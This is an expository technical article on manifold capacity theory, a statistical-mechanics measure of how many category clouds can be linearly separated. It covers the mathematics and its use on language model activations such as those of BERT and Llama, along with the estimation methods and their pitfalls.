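# Manifold capacity theory applied to language model representations

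## What is a class manifold, and why count how many can be separated?

Manifold capacity measures how well a neural network keeps categories apart. If a set of categories is split into two groups at random, a flat boundary in the network's internal representation may or may not separate the groups. The capacity is the largest number of categories, per dimension of that representation, for which a flat boundary usually can. The theory comes from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that predicts the behaviour of large collections from averages. Researchers first applied it to artificial networks for vision and hearing. Since 2020 they have also used it on language models, to find the layer, or the word of an answer, at which a model's internal state separates nouns from verbs, joy from anger, or true from false.

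### From text to a cloud of vectors

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (*PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can serve as the coordinates of a point. In BERT, a language model from 2018, the list has 768 numbers, so each token is a point in a 768-dimensional space. Each layer of the model then changes the vector. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

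Each layer changes the vector by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector (its embedding) and the output of every earlier layer. Within each layer, attention copies information from the residual streams of other tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron processes each position on its own. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a text-generating model, those scores are the prediction of the next token.

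The word "close" is a verb in "they will close the factory", an adjective in "a close race" and a noun in "the close of trading". BERT starts from the same token vector in all three sentences and adds only information about position. If the verb and the noun are at the same position in their sentences, their starting vectors are identical, and any information that separates them has to come from the neighbouring words. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou et al., 2020), the first application of manifold capacity to transformers, found exact coincidences of this kind in 0.032% of the pairs in its part-of-speech data at the embedding layer, and none in higher layers.

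If we run a few hundred sentences containing "close" through the model, record the vector for "close" at one layer each time, and sort the vectors by part of speech, we get three clouds of points. Each cloud is a class manifold, which is the set of activation vectors that the model produces at a given layer for sampled inputs that share a label. In mathematics a manifold is a smooth surface, but a class manifold of this kind is a finite set of points.

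The analyst chooses the labels, so the same points can belong to different manifolds. All the vectors for "close", whatever its part of speech, form one word manifold, while its verb vectors also belong to a verb manifold with those for "buy" and "look". Mamou and colleagues studied both kinds of manifold, using 80 frequent words and 33 part-of-speech tags from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus of English, with 50 randomly drawn instances per label. Labels can also apply to units longer than a word. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) grouped whole sentences by sentiment, topic or intent, and represented each sentence by either the average of its token vectors or the vector at the last token of the prompt. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) grouped activations by whether one step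 of a logic puzzle came out true or false.

### Drawing a plane between the clouds

A linear readout is a classifier that multiplies each coordinate of a vector by a weight, adds up the products and checks whether the total is positive or negative. Geometrically, it is a plane with one class on each side. A readout for the verb "close" would need weights that give positive totals for the verb vectors and negative totals for the rest.

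Linear separability matters in a transformer because each layer takes its input from the residual stream through a linear projection, and the unembedding is a set of linear readouts, one per vocabulary token. If a plane can separate two classes, the next component can use that distinction directly. However, multilayer perceptrons are nonlinear, so a network can also work with classes that no plane separates, and a failed linear test does not show that the information is missing.

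A dichotomy assigns plus or minus to each whole manifold, and the readout plane must have every point of the plus manifolds on one side and every point of the minus manifolds on the other. The three clouds for "close" can be split into two groups in only three ways: verb against the rest, noun against the rest, and adjective against the rest. For 33 part-of-speech tags there are more than eight billion assignments of plus and minus, so researchers sample them at random.

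The common way to look for a label in a model's activations is to train a probe, a classifier (usually linear) that learns to predict the label from frozen activations. Its accuracy on fresh examples is used to measure how much the layer encodes about the label. Probes take little compute and researchers have learned a great deal from them, but points in high-dimensional space are easy to separate. Fifty vectors for each of the three uses of "close" make 150 points. In 768 dimensions, unless the points are arranged in some special way, a plane can split them into any two groups, including one that puts half the verbs with half the nouns. The existence of a separating plane therefore doesn't show that the layer encodes the difference between the uses.

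Testing on unseen sentences removes part of this problem. But Chun and colleagues note that the probe's score still depends on the optimiser, the regularisation, how unequal classes are handled and how the data are split into training and test sets. They also cite earlier work showing that probes can score well even on control tasks with random labels.

Capacity measures how many class manifolds can be separated per dimension, not just whether they can be separated. To compute it, researchers project a layer's manifolds onto fewer and fewer random dimensions until a plane can separate only half of the random dichotomies. The critical dimension is the number of dimensions at that point, and capacity is the number of manifolds divided by it. Suppose that 80 word manifolds reach this point at 400 dimensions in one layer and at 200 in another. The capacities are 0.2 and 0.4, so the second layer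 packs its words twice as efficiently, even though a plane in the full 768 dimensions might have separated them in both layers. Computing capacity doesn't require training a probe. Shuffling the labels gives a floor for comparison, because shuffled manifolds have no structure that helps a plane separate them. The theory also predicts capacity from the manifolds' size, the number of directions in which they spread, and the correlations between their centres.

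Probes and capacity show what a layer represents without interfering with the model. *PatchLens* distinguishes these observational techniques from interventional ones, which alter an activation and measure the change in the output, and so show what the model uses. One common intervention, activation patching, takes an activation from one run and inserts it into another. For example, one could insert the noun vector for "close" into the sentence about the factory and check whether the model still predicts "the" as the next word. If the prediction does not change, the noun and verb clouds may play no part in the model's choice, even if they are well separated at that layer.

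### Untangling in vision and speech

The idea that networks work by pulling such clouds apart is older than transformers. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, proposed it to explain how primates recognise objects. A glimpse of a face produces a pattern of activity across roughly a million retinal ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals out of the eye. This pattern is one point in a space of about a million dimensions. If the head turns a little, the point moves. The points for all the images that Joe's face could produce form a continuous curved surface, Joe's object manifold, and those for Sam's face form another. Here "manifold" has its ordinary geometric meaning.

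On the retina, these surfaces are crumpled together like two sheets of paper. They never cross, so the information about identity is present, but no plane can separate them. DiCarlo and Cox called this tangling and argued that it makes recognition hard, more than noise or missing information does. They hypothesized that each stage of the visual pathway reformats the signal a little, until the surfaces are flat enough and far enough apart for a linear readout. A single neuron could carry out this readout by summing weighted inputs and applying a threshold.

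DiCarlo and Cox's evidence came from the monkey inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway. A linear classifier could identify an object's category from about 200 neurons there, despite changes in the object's position and size, and more powerful nonlinear classifiers did little better. The same classifiers failed on an equally large simulated population of neurons from the primary visual cortex, an early stage. This is decent support for the claim that the format improves along the pathway. DiCarlo and Cox said nobody knew how the brain does the reformatting.

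Capacity made it possible to test the hypothesis quantitatively. In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) measured it layer by layer in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, three networks trained to name the objects in photographs. At the pixel level, the clouds for different objects were barely distinguishable from randomly labelled points. In the last layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, capacity was about ten times that random level, with most of the rise late in the network.

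The clouds also changed shape across the layers of AlexNet. Their effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which a cloud spreads, fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20, and their radius relative to the distance between their centres fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. The fall in dimension contributed more to capacity. When Cohen and colleagues recomputed the capacity with the radius fixed at its pixel value and let only the dimension fall, they recovered from 90% of the full capacity in early layers to 55% in the last ones. Shrinking the radius alone raised it only a little. An untrained network with the same architecture showed almost no improvement, so the gain came from training.

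They also altered the clouds directly. Inflating each one around its centre lowered the capacity, while replacing each with a ball of matching radius and dimension left it nearly unchanged. These results tie capacity firmly to geometry. The test is weaker than an intervention in the sense above, because they then measured capacity again rather than whether AlexNet still recognised the object.

Stephenson, Feather and colleagues (2019) applied the method to speech in *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*. In a network trained to recognise spoken words, each word's manifold consisted of recordings of different speakers saying it, and word capacity rose through the layers. Word capacity also rose in Deep Speech 2, which was trained only to output letters, without word labels. Phonemes and parts of speech also became easier to separate in Deep Speech 2, though by the final layers words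 were much easier to separate than phonemes.

In the word-recognition network, by contrast, the clouds for individual speakers became harder to separate with depth, and ended up more tangled than in the same network before training. When Stephenson and colleagues trained the same architecture to recognise speakers instead, the speaker clouds separated but the word clouds did not. Which clouds a network separates therefore depends on its training objective, and it can tangle those the objective does not need.

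Word capacity in Deep Speech 2 also depended on when it was measured. At single time steps, it was at its theoretical minimum far from the word and peaked at 3.6 times that minimum near it. When all time steps were pooled, it was 1.4 times the minimum, so averaging over a whole sequence can hide a short period of high separability.

These results lead us to expect that capacity in language models will rise with depth for the categories that training rewards. However, SueYeon Chung is an author of both studies and of all three language-model studies named earlier, so most of this evidence comes from one circle of collaborators. High capacity is also not better for every task. In a later review, *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) report that, in their theory, a readout learns a new category from a few examples more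 easily when clouds spread over more dimensions. Capacity, by contrast, is higher when clouds spread over fewer dimensions. They also found that object manifolds become high-dimensional in the early layers of a trained image network and then contract, while in the monkey's visual pathway they stay low-dimensional in the later areas.

### Why language is a harder case

An image classifier only has to assign each picture a label. Its training doesn't penalise it for discarding the lighting or the angle of a panda's head, so its final vector can encode "panda" and little else. A transformer language model can't discard information this way, because a single vector serves several purposes at once.

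A decoder-only model reads text from left to right and predicts the next token. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes the prediction as starting out as the embedding of the current word, which the layers then update by addition. In "they will close the factory", the vector that begins as "close" must therefore end up giving "the" a high score. Along the way, it has to absorb from "they will" that "close" is a verb. It must also stay informative about "close", since later positions draw on it through attention, so that the vector for "factory" can reflect that the factory is shutting down. Mamou and colleagues describe this as a competition between gaining information from the neighbouring words and not losing information about the original one.

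The vector also has limited room. Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of those neurons communicate through the stream. They saw hints that some components free up space by reading information from the stream and writing back its negative. If that is common, a class could be easy to separate at one layer but not a few layers later, because the model no longer uses that information.

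Capacity also depends on which words the model can use at each position. In "a close race", a decoder-only model computes the vector for "close" before it reaches "race". At that point the text is "a close", which could also continue as "a close of trading". The linguist who labelled the word an adjective had read the whole phrase, so some overlap between the adjective and noun clouds reflects real ambiguity rather than a failure of the model. BERT avoids this problem by reading in both directions, but its training creates another. It learns by filling in hidden words, so the vector at a hidden position starts with no information about which word is missing, and the layers must turn it into a prediction of that word. At a visible position, the vector starts as an almost pure record of the word, and the layers can hardly make "close" more distinct from other words than it already is. For the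 same label in the same model, capacity might therefore rise with depth at hidden positions and fall at visible ones.

None of this rules out untangling. DiCarlo and Cox stressed that a high-dimensional space can hold many object manifolds, each separable from the rest by a plane, while other planes in the same space still indicate the object's pose. A manifold can therefore be flat without shrinking to a point. A transformer could similarly encode part of speech along some directions and the next word along others, but the extra information would still widen the cloud of vectors for each part of speech. For example, the vectors for the verb "close" in "close the factory" and "close in on the leader" ought to differ by the last layer, because the model has to predict "the" after one and "in" after the other. That difference spreads out the verb cloud even though both vectors have the same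 grammatical label.

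## How does capacity follow from the size and shape of the manifolds?

A wide cloud is harder to separate from its neighbours than a narrow one, and manifold capacity theory quantifies the difference. Its basic measure is the number of dimensions each cloud uses, which is the inverse of the capacity. At a capacity of 0.2, for example, each cloud uses five dimensions. The theory starts from the smallest possible cloud, a single point.

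### Counting the dichotomies of points

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many dichotomies of P points in N dimensions a plane through the origin can separate. The count requires only that the points be in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent, which is almost always true of random points.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Take a dichotomy that some plane already separates, and add a new point. If one of the separating planes passes through the new point, a tiny tilt puts the point on either side, so the old dichotomy turns into two. If none does, the new point can only go on one side, and the old dichotomy turns into one. A plane that has to pass through a given point has one dimension fewer to move in. The number of dichotomies that double is therefore the count for the same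 points in N − 1 dimensions. Writing C(P, N) for the count,

C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1)

A single point has two dichotomies, plus and minus. Starting from there, the recursion gives

C(P, N) = 2 × [the sum of (P − 1 choose i) for i = 0 to N − 1]

For points in general position, a plane through the origin can separate 6 of the 8 possible dichotomies of three points in two dimensions, and 8 of the 16 for four points. When there are no more points than dimensions, as with the 150 vectors for "close" in BERT, a plane can separate every dichotomy.

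When P is 2N, a plane can separate exactly half of the dichotomies. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) uses this point to define the capacity, which is therefore 2 points per dimension. When N is large, the fraction of separable dichotomies falls sharply around this point. By Cover's formula, a plane in 768 dimensions can separate about 98% of the dichotomies of 1,459 points, half for 1,536 points and about 3% for 1,613. In a space that large, defining capacity by nearly all of the dichotomies instead of half would change it little.

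### Adding a margin

Cover's count includes planes that only just miss a point. In work published in 1987 and 1988, the physicist Elizabeth Gardner required every point to be on the correct side of the plane by at least a margin k.

She also measured the volume of the set of readouts that work, instead of counting dichotomies. Multiplying all N weights of a readout by the same positive number doesn't change any of its decisions, so we can fix the length of the weight vector. All possible readouts then form the surface of a sphere. Each new point rules out the part of the surface where the readout gives the wrong sign or too small a margin. The capacity is the number of points per dimension at which a typical set of points rules out the whole surface.

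Gardner's result is

1/α(k) = (1 + k²)Φ(k) + kφ(k)

Here α(k) is the capacity at margin k, Φ(k) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below k, and φ(k) is the standard normal density at k. The margin is measured in units of the typical score a random readout gives a point. At k = 0 the right-hand side is ½, so the capacity is 2, as Cover found. A margin of 1 lowers the capacity to 0.52, and a margin of 2 lowers it to 0.20. From about k = 2 upwards, 1/α is very close to 1 + k².

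We can see where the formula comes from by adding one more point to a large set. The readout that suits the other points gives the new point a score, which we multiply by the point's label (+1 or −1) to get a random normal number t. If t is below the margin k, the readout has to shift the score by k − t. The formula's right-hand side is the average squared shift, counting zero for points that need none. At zero margin, half of the points need no shift and the other half need a squared shift of 1 on average, so a point uses up half a dimension.

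Gardner derived the result for points with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets that lacked a mathematical justification. Shcherbina and Tirozzi, in *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem*, later proved it for all margins of zero or more, and Stojnic (2013), in *Another look at the Gardner problem*, proved it again more simply.

### From points to clouds

The simplest cloud with any extent is a line segment. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, calculated the capacity for segments with random positions and directions. At zero margin it is

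1/α = ½ + (2/π) arctan R

where R is half the segment's length, relative to the length of the vector from the origin to its centre. At R = 0 the segments are points and the capacity is 2. At R = 1 it is 1, for a simple reason: the two ends of each segment are then statistically unrelated, so P segments are as hard to separate as 2P random points. By the same argument, clouds of 50 unrelated points each have a capacity of 2/50, or 0.04, which allows about 31 clouds in 768 dimensions.

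As R grows without limit, the capacity falls to ⅔. An infinite line crosses any plane that isn't parallel to it, so the readout's weight vector must be perpendicular to every line. This uses one dimension per line, in addition to the half dimension for its centre.

Two years later, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) solved the problem for manifolds of any shape in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*. They place each manifold in its own flat subspace of D dimensions, at some distance from the origin. The manifold can be a smooth surface or a finite set of points. Only its convex hull (the smallest convex shape that contains it) matters, because a plane with all the points on one side also has the whole hull on that side.

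They describe each point of a manifold by a list S of D + 1 numbers. D of these numbers locate the point within the subspace, and the last one, which they set to 1, is the subspace's distance from the origin. At zero margin the capacity is

1/α = the average over T of the smallest ‖V − T‖², where V·S ≥ 0 for every point S of the manifold

T is a list of D + 1 independent standard normal numbers, and it replaces the random score t used for a point. It contains the overlaps between the manifold's own axes and the readout that fits all the other manifolds, with the sign flipped to match the label. V contains the same overlaps after the readout has adjusted to this manifold, and the condition V·S ≥ 0 puts every point on the manifold on the correct side. The squared distance from T to the nearest allowed V is the size of the adjustment, and its average is the number of dimensions that one manifold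 uses up. For a margin k, the condition becomes V·S ≥ k. If the manifold is a single point, the formula reduces to Gardner's.

For a ball whose radius equals its centre's distance from the origin, we can calculate the capacity without integrals. The allowed values of V form a cone that opens at 45 degrees from its axis, and the points of the ball, scaled by all positive factors, fill an identical cone. Each random T splits into two perpendicular pieces, V and the adjustment, which by symmetry have the same average squared length. The squared length of T averages D + 1, so that of the adjustment averages (D + 1)/2, and the capacity is 2/(D + 1). This matches the value Chung and colleagues found for balls in 2015.

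### What the replica method contributes

The replica method reduces the original problem, which involves thousands of random clouds at once, to a formula involving one cloud and one random vector.

Let Z be the volume of the set of readouts that separate a given random arrangement of manifolds. We want its typical value. The plain average of Z is a poor guide to that, because a few lucky arrangements with a huge volume can dominate it, so Gardner averaged log Z instead. The logarithm makes the average hard to calculate directly, and the replica method gets around this with an identity:

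average of log Z = the limit, as n goes to 0, of (average of Zⁿ − 1)/n

For a whole number n, Zⁿ is the volume for n copies of the readout that all classify the same manifolds. Averaging over the random positions is now a standard Gaussian integral, and the result depends only on the overlaps between copies, which measure how similar their weight vectors are. Chung and colleagues assume that every pair of copies has the same overlap q, which is called replica symmetry, and then let n go to zero.

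As we add manifolds, the set of working readouts shrinks and the remaining readouts become more alike, so q rises towards 1. Near q = 1, the average of log Z is proportional to 1 − α × (the average squared distance from T to V). This expression reaches zero when α is the inverse of the average squared distance, which is the formula above.

The replica calculation lets a whole number go to zero, a step that needs justification. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, reached Gardner's result without this step by adding one pattern or one weight at a time and working out how the rest respond. The derivation also showed that, in physical terms, replica symmetry assumes that within the set of working readouts, the individual weights are only weakly correlated with each other, and so are the constraints from different patterns. Shcherbina and Tirozzi's proof relies on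 this set being convex.

Their theorem covers only points. With manifolds, every point of every cloud still rules out one side of a plane in the space of readouts, so the set of working readouts has the same convex structure. That makes the replica answer credible for manifolds too. In simulations by Chung and colleagues, the capacities for ellipsoids, polytopes and closed curves agreed well with the formula. One test used 100-dimensional polytopes in a 200-dimensional space, although the theory assumes that N is far larger than D.

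### Anchor points, radius and dimension

The solution to the minimisation always has the form V = T + λS*, where λ ≥ 0 and S* is a point in the manifold's convex hull called the anchor point. If we replaced every manifold by its anchor point, the separating plane with the largest margin would not change.

The position of the anchor point also depends on the other manifolds, through T. If the plane is well clear of the cloud, λ is zero and the cloud has no influence on the plane. If the plane touches the cloud, the anchor point is on the boundary of the hull. The hull of a finite set of points has corners, edges and flat faces, and the plane can touch any of them. When it touches a whole face, the anchor point is somewhere inside that face, so the anchor point of the verb cloud for "close" may be a weighted average of several BERT vectors rather than a vector that BERT produced. For very large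 clouds, the readout can be perpendicular to every direction in which the cloud extends. The whole cloud is then at the same distance from the plane, and the anchor point is in the interior of the hull.

Since T is random, a manifold has a whole distribution of anchor points, and the effective radius R and effective dimension D summarise it. Let s be the anchor point's offset from the manifold's centre, in units of the centre's distance from the origin, and let t be the part of T that lies within the manifold's subspace. Then

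R² = the average of ‖s‖²

D = the average of (t · s/‖s‖)²

The radius is the typical distance of the anchor points from the centre. The dimension D is the average of the squared product. For a ball, the anchor point is always directly opposite t, so the magnitude of the product is the full length of t, and D is the number of dimensions the ball spans. For a cloud shaped like a needle, the anchor point is near one of the two tips whatever t is, so the product depends on only one component of t and D is close to 1.

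Most shapes fall in between, and their effective dimension can be far below the number of directions they span. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021), Chung's thesis, therefore distinguishes the dimension of the whole space, the dimension that a manifold's points span, and the effective dimension that governs classification. Chung and colleagues calculate the effective dimension of a polytope with two opposite corners along each of its axes. When the polytope is small, its effective dimension is about twice the natural logarithm of the number of axes, or about 9 for 100 axes.

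However, the effective dimension also depends on the cloud's size. One of their examples is an ellipsoid with 10 long axes and 190 that are a tenth as long. When the ellipsoid is small, its effective dimension is about 14, because the long axes dominate. As the ellipsoid grows without changing shape, its effective dimension climbs towards 200, because even the short axes then stick out far enough to cross the plane. The participation ratio, which counts dimensions from the variance along each axis, is about 14 at every size. It therefore approximates the effective dimension well for small clouds but underestimates it for large ones.

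### Worked numbers

For clouds with a large enough effective dimension, Chung and colleagues found that R and D alone determine the capacity to a good approximation. In practice a D of about 5 is enough. The cloud then behaves like a ball with the same R and D, and the ball behaves like a single point with an extra margin:

α ≈ α(k), with k = R√D / √(1 + R²)

where α(k) is Gardner's formula. The readout overlaps a little with each of the ball's D axes, and each overlap is typically of size 1. Together they have a length of √D, so the ball reaches R√D closer to the plane than its centre does. If the ball is to stay on its own side, its centre needs a margin of at least that much. The denominator corrects for the fact that a point on the edge of the ball is further from the origin than the centre is.

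When R = 1 and D = 10, k is 2.24 and 1/α is 6 × 0.987 + 2.24 × 0.033, or about 6.0. Each cloud uses about six dimensions, so the capacity is about 0.167 and BERT's 768 dimensions have room for about 128 such clouds. The table compares this capacity with that of smaller clouds and that of true balls, which follows from the 2015 calculation by Chung and colleagues.

| Radius R | Dimension D | Equivalent margin k | Approximate capacity | Clouds in 768 dimensions | Capacity of true balls |
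|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (points) | – | 0 | 2 | 1,536 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.41 | 0.34 | 258 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.58 | 0.29 | 221 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.24 | 0.167 | 128 | 0.182 |

The approximation is about 8% too low in the last row and 14% too low in the row above. In both rows, it overestimates the number of dimensions needed per cloud by about 0.5, which matters less as D grows. It is accurate enough for comparing layers, but not for determining an exact number of categories.

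Halving the radius R from 1 to 0.5 roughly doubles the capacity, while halving the dimension D from 10 to 5 raises it by about 70%. For larger manifolds, halving the dimension has the greater effect. The squared margin is D × R²/(1 + R²). When R is well above 1, the fraction is close to 1 and shrinking the radius a little hardly changes it, but the squared margin is proportional to D at any radius.

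This is why the fall in dimension mattered more than the fall in radius in AlexNet. With rounded values for the early layers (R = 1.4, D = 80) and the last ones (R = 0.8, D = 20), the formula gives capacities of 0.019 and 0.114. Lowering only the radius raises capacity to 0.031, while lowering only the dimension raises it to 0.070. The latter is about 60% of the final value, close to the 55% that Cohen and colleagues found.

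*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) summarises the trade-off as a rule that capacity stays the same as long as R√D does. This rule works only for small clouds. A cloud with R = 1 and D = 10 has about the same R√D as one with R = 0.32 and D = 100, but the approximation gives a capacity of 0.167 for the first and 0.099 for the second.

Real categories differ in size, and Chung and colleagues show that for a mixture we should average the number of dimensions each manifold uses up, not the capacities. If half of the manifolds use up 6 dimensions each and half use up 3, the average is 4.5 and the capacity is 1/4.5, or about 0.22. A few large categories can therefore lower the capacity of a layer in which most categories are compact.

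### Very small and very large clouds

A cloud that spans D dimensions uses up between ½ and D + ½ dimensions, whatever its shape. The lower figure applies to a point, which is what a cloud becomes as its radius shrinks to zero.

The upper figure applies to clouds so large that they fill their subspaces. The readout must then be perpendicular to all D directions of all P clouds, which leaves N − PD dimensions. Each cloud is a single point in the remaining space, and Cover's result allows 2(N − PD) points there. Setting P equal to that number gives P/N = 2/(1 + 2D), or one cloud per D + ½ dimensions. For clouds that span 10 dimensions, the number that fit into 768 dimensions falls from 1,536 to 73 as the clouds grow.

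Most of the drop in capacity between these limits happens when R is around 1/√D. A cloud that spreads over many dimensions must be narrow in each of them to keep a high capacity. For example, with D = 100, a radius of 0.1 makes k about 1 and cuts the capacity from 2 to about 0.5. When R√D is much larger than 1, the capacity is approximately (1 + 1/R²)/D.

The theory assumes that D stays fixed while N grows without limit, but real activations don't fit this assumption. A cloud of activations usually extends at least slightly in every direction that the number of samples allows. Chung and colleagues tested such a case with ellipsoids whose axes they took from one image category in the last layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The layer has 1,024 dimensions, and the ellipsoids spanned 1,023 of them. The predicted capacities still agreed with the simulated ones. While the ellipsoids were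 small, their effective dimension was only about 15, because most of the axes were very short. When they were scaled up, their effective dimension rose quickly and the capacity fell sharply towards 1/D.

### Clouds that are not randomly placed

The formula for a single manifold assumes that the centres and axes of the manifolds are independent random vectors, so that no two categories are more alike than any others. This is hard to defend for language. For example, the Penn Treebank has separate tags for the past tense ("they closed the factory") and the past participle ("they have closed the factory"), and we expect their clouds to be much closer to each other than either is to the cloud for prepositions.

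*Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung, 2022) extends the theory to manifolds with correlated centres and axes. Its formula still averages the squared distance from a random T to the nearest allowed V, but it does so for all the manifolds together and stretches the distance in some directions. These directions depend on both the correlations and the labels. If two manifolds are close together, it is easier to give them the same label than opposite labels, and the formula averages over both cases.

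For balls in which every pair of centres has the same correlation ψ and every pair of corresponding axes has the same correlation λ, the correlations affect capacity like changes of size. Centre correlation is equivalent to multiplying the centres' distance from the origin by √(1 − ψ), and axis correlation is equivalent to multiplying the radius by √(1 − λ). At zero margin, only the ratio of the rescaled radius to the rescaled distance matters.

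In the earlier example with R = 1 and D = 10, a centre correlation of 0.5 raises the effective ratio of radius to centre distance to 1.41, and the number of clouds that fit into 768 dimensions falls from about 128 to about 100. An axis correlation of 0.5 lowers the ratio to 0.71 and raises the number to about 178. If both correlations are 0.5, their effects cancel. Capacity falls to zero as the centre correlation approaches 1, and it rises to that of points as the axis correlation approaches 1, however large the balls are.

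Axis correlation raises capacity because a single constraint on the readout can remove the effect of variation that the manifolds share. Suppose every word's vector shifts in the same direction when the word moves from the start of a sentence to the end. A readout perpendicular to that direction is unaffected by the shift for every word. If each word's vector shifted in its own direction, the readout would have to be perpendicular to as many directions as there are words to be unaffected.

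Correlations of this kind are strong enough in trained networks to affect estimates of capacity. Wakhloo and colleagues compared three estimates for ResNet-50, trained on images without labels, with a direct simulation. Their own estimate followed the simulation, but an older method, which first removes the directions that the centres share, considerably overestimated the capacity in the later layers. Mamou and colleagues' geometric analysis of BERT, published in 2020, predates this theory.

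Correlated centres also make a low capacity harder to interpret. If a layer places all the verb tags near each other and far from the noun tags, separating verbs from nouns becomes easier. But most random dichotomies assign some verb tags to plus and others to minus, and these dichotomies become harder to separate. A layer can therefore lose capacity while organising categories in a linguistically sensible way.

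Capacity also depends on how many of the labels are positive. The standard theory assumes that each manifold is equally likely to be labeled plus or minus, whereas a readout for a single part of speech has to separate one cloud from all the others. For points, Gardner's theory gives a much higher capacity when only a small fraction f of the labels is positive, provided that the plane doesn't have to pass through the origin. Chung and colleagues found that clouds benefit in the same way only if f × R² is well below 1. With one tag out of 33, f is about 0.03, so a cloud with a radius of 1 benefits but one with a radius of 10 doesn't. Capacity for balanced labels is thus a poor guide to how easily a readout can pick out one tag.

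More recent work builds the correlations into the measures. *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency* (GLUE), a 2025 framework, computes the anchor points of all the manifolds jointly. It defines a manifold's centre as its average anchor point and its axes as the deviations from that average (*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, 2025). *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) lists four GLUE measures: radius, dimension, centre alignment between classes, and axis alignment between classes. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) instead uses radius, dimension and utility, which measures excessive compression.

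For uncorrelated random balls, the GLUE radius and dimension are those of the balls. For correlated clouds, they can differ from the 2017 definitions because the joint calculation counts a direction only once when several clouds share it. A lower effective dimension in a GLUE analysis may therefore mean that the categories have begun to vary along the same directions, even if no single cloud has become flatter.

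## How is capacity estimated from a model's activations, and what can distort it?

The theory describes point clouds of known shape, but researchers have only samples from a language model, usually 20 to 130 activation vectors per class. In their main experiment, Kirsanov and colleagues represent 500 sentences in five classes as 500 points in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder-only model. As with the vectors for "close" in BERT, there are fewer points than dimensions, so a plane can separate the points under almost any labelling, and the classes would be separable at nearly every layer. Researchers therefore reduce the number of dimensions until the classes are no longer separable at some layers.

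### Simulation

The direct method removes dimensions by random projection. We multiply each activation vector by a matrix with n rows of random normal numbers, so that each of the n new coordinates is a random weighted sum of all the old ones. As long as n is not too small, this roughly preserves the relative distances between points. The search for the critical dimension then runs as follows:

1. Start with n halfway between 0 and the full width of the layer.
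2. Project all the points to n dimensions, give each manifold a random plus or minus, and check with a linear classifier whether a plane separates the two sides. Repeat for many random dichotomies.
3. If the plane exists for more than half of them, move n down to the middle of the range below. If it exists for fewer than half, move n up. Continue until the fraction is close to one half.

This is a bisection search, which takes about ten steps in BERT's 768 dimensions. Mamou and colleagues tested 51 dichotomies at each step and stopped when the fraction was within 0.05 of one half. A fraction from 51 trials has a sampling error of about 0.07, which is larger than their tolerance, but this barely affects the estimate because the fraction changes steeply with n. For 33 tags with 20 unrelated points each, the critical dimension is 330, and an error of 0.07 in the fraction moves it by only about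 2.

Simulation can fail to measure capacity in two cases. The first is when two manifolds share a point. No plane can put that point on both sides, so every dichotomy that gives the two manifolds opposite signs fails at any n. These are half of all dichotomies, so the search may never find a critical dimension. Mamou and colleagues left out the embedding layer for this reason, since a few identical vectors there carry two different tags. The second case is when the critical dimension exceeds the model's width. Eighty words with 20 unrelated points each would need 800 dimensions, and BERT has only 768, so a simulation can't measure a capacity that low.

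Studies also differ slightly in how they define the critical dimension. Kirsanov and colleagues use the inflection point of the curve that relates the separable fraction to n. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* uses a sum over the whole curve. The printed formula adds up the separable fractions, which gives roughly the full width minus the critical dimension, so an implementation should add up the inseparable fractions instead. With that correction, all of these definitions give nearly the same number when the transition is sharp.

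### The mean-field estimate

The second estimator uses the formula for a single manifold. For example, Mamou and colleagues sampled 50 vectors for determiners such as "the". These vectors span at most 49 dimensions, plus one for the distance from the origin. The procedure draws a random list T and finds the nearest allowed V by solving a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The squared distance between T and V is one sample of the number of dimensions that determiners use up.

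Mamou and colleagues drew 300 such lists per manifold, averaged the squared distances for each manifold and then across manifolds, and took the reciprocal. For a cloud of 50 unrelated points, 300 draws give a sampling error of about 2%. Each draw also produces an anchor point, and the anchor points are used to calculate the effective radius and dimension, which simulation doesn't provide.

They ran both methods on the same 20 points per manifold, for several kinds of label and at every BERT layer after the embedding, and the capacities matched closely. This is good evidence that the formula works on their data. However, their main results use 50 points per manifold, so they tested the formula on smaller sets of points than the ones they interpreted.

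The match may also not hold for other models, because the mean-field formula assumes that the manifolds are uncorrelated. In *Neural Manifold Capacity Captures Representation Geometry, Correlations, and Task-Efficiency Across Species*, Chou, Arend and colleagues (2024) point out that this assumption restricts the method to data with low correlations and that the capacities are sometimes inaccurate. The overestimate in the later layers of ResNet-50, described earlier, is the most damaging kind of error because it looks just like untangling. The formula's estimates should therefore be checked against simulation for each new model.

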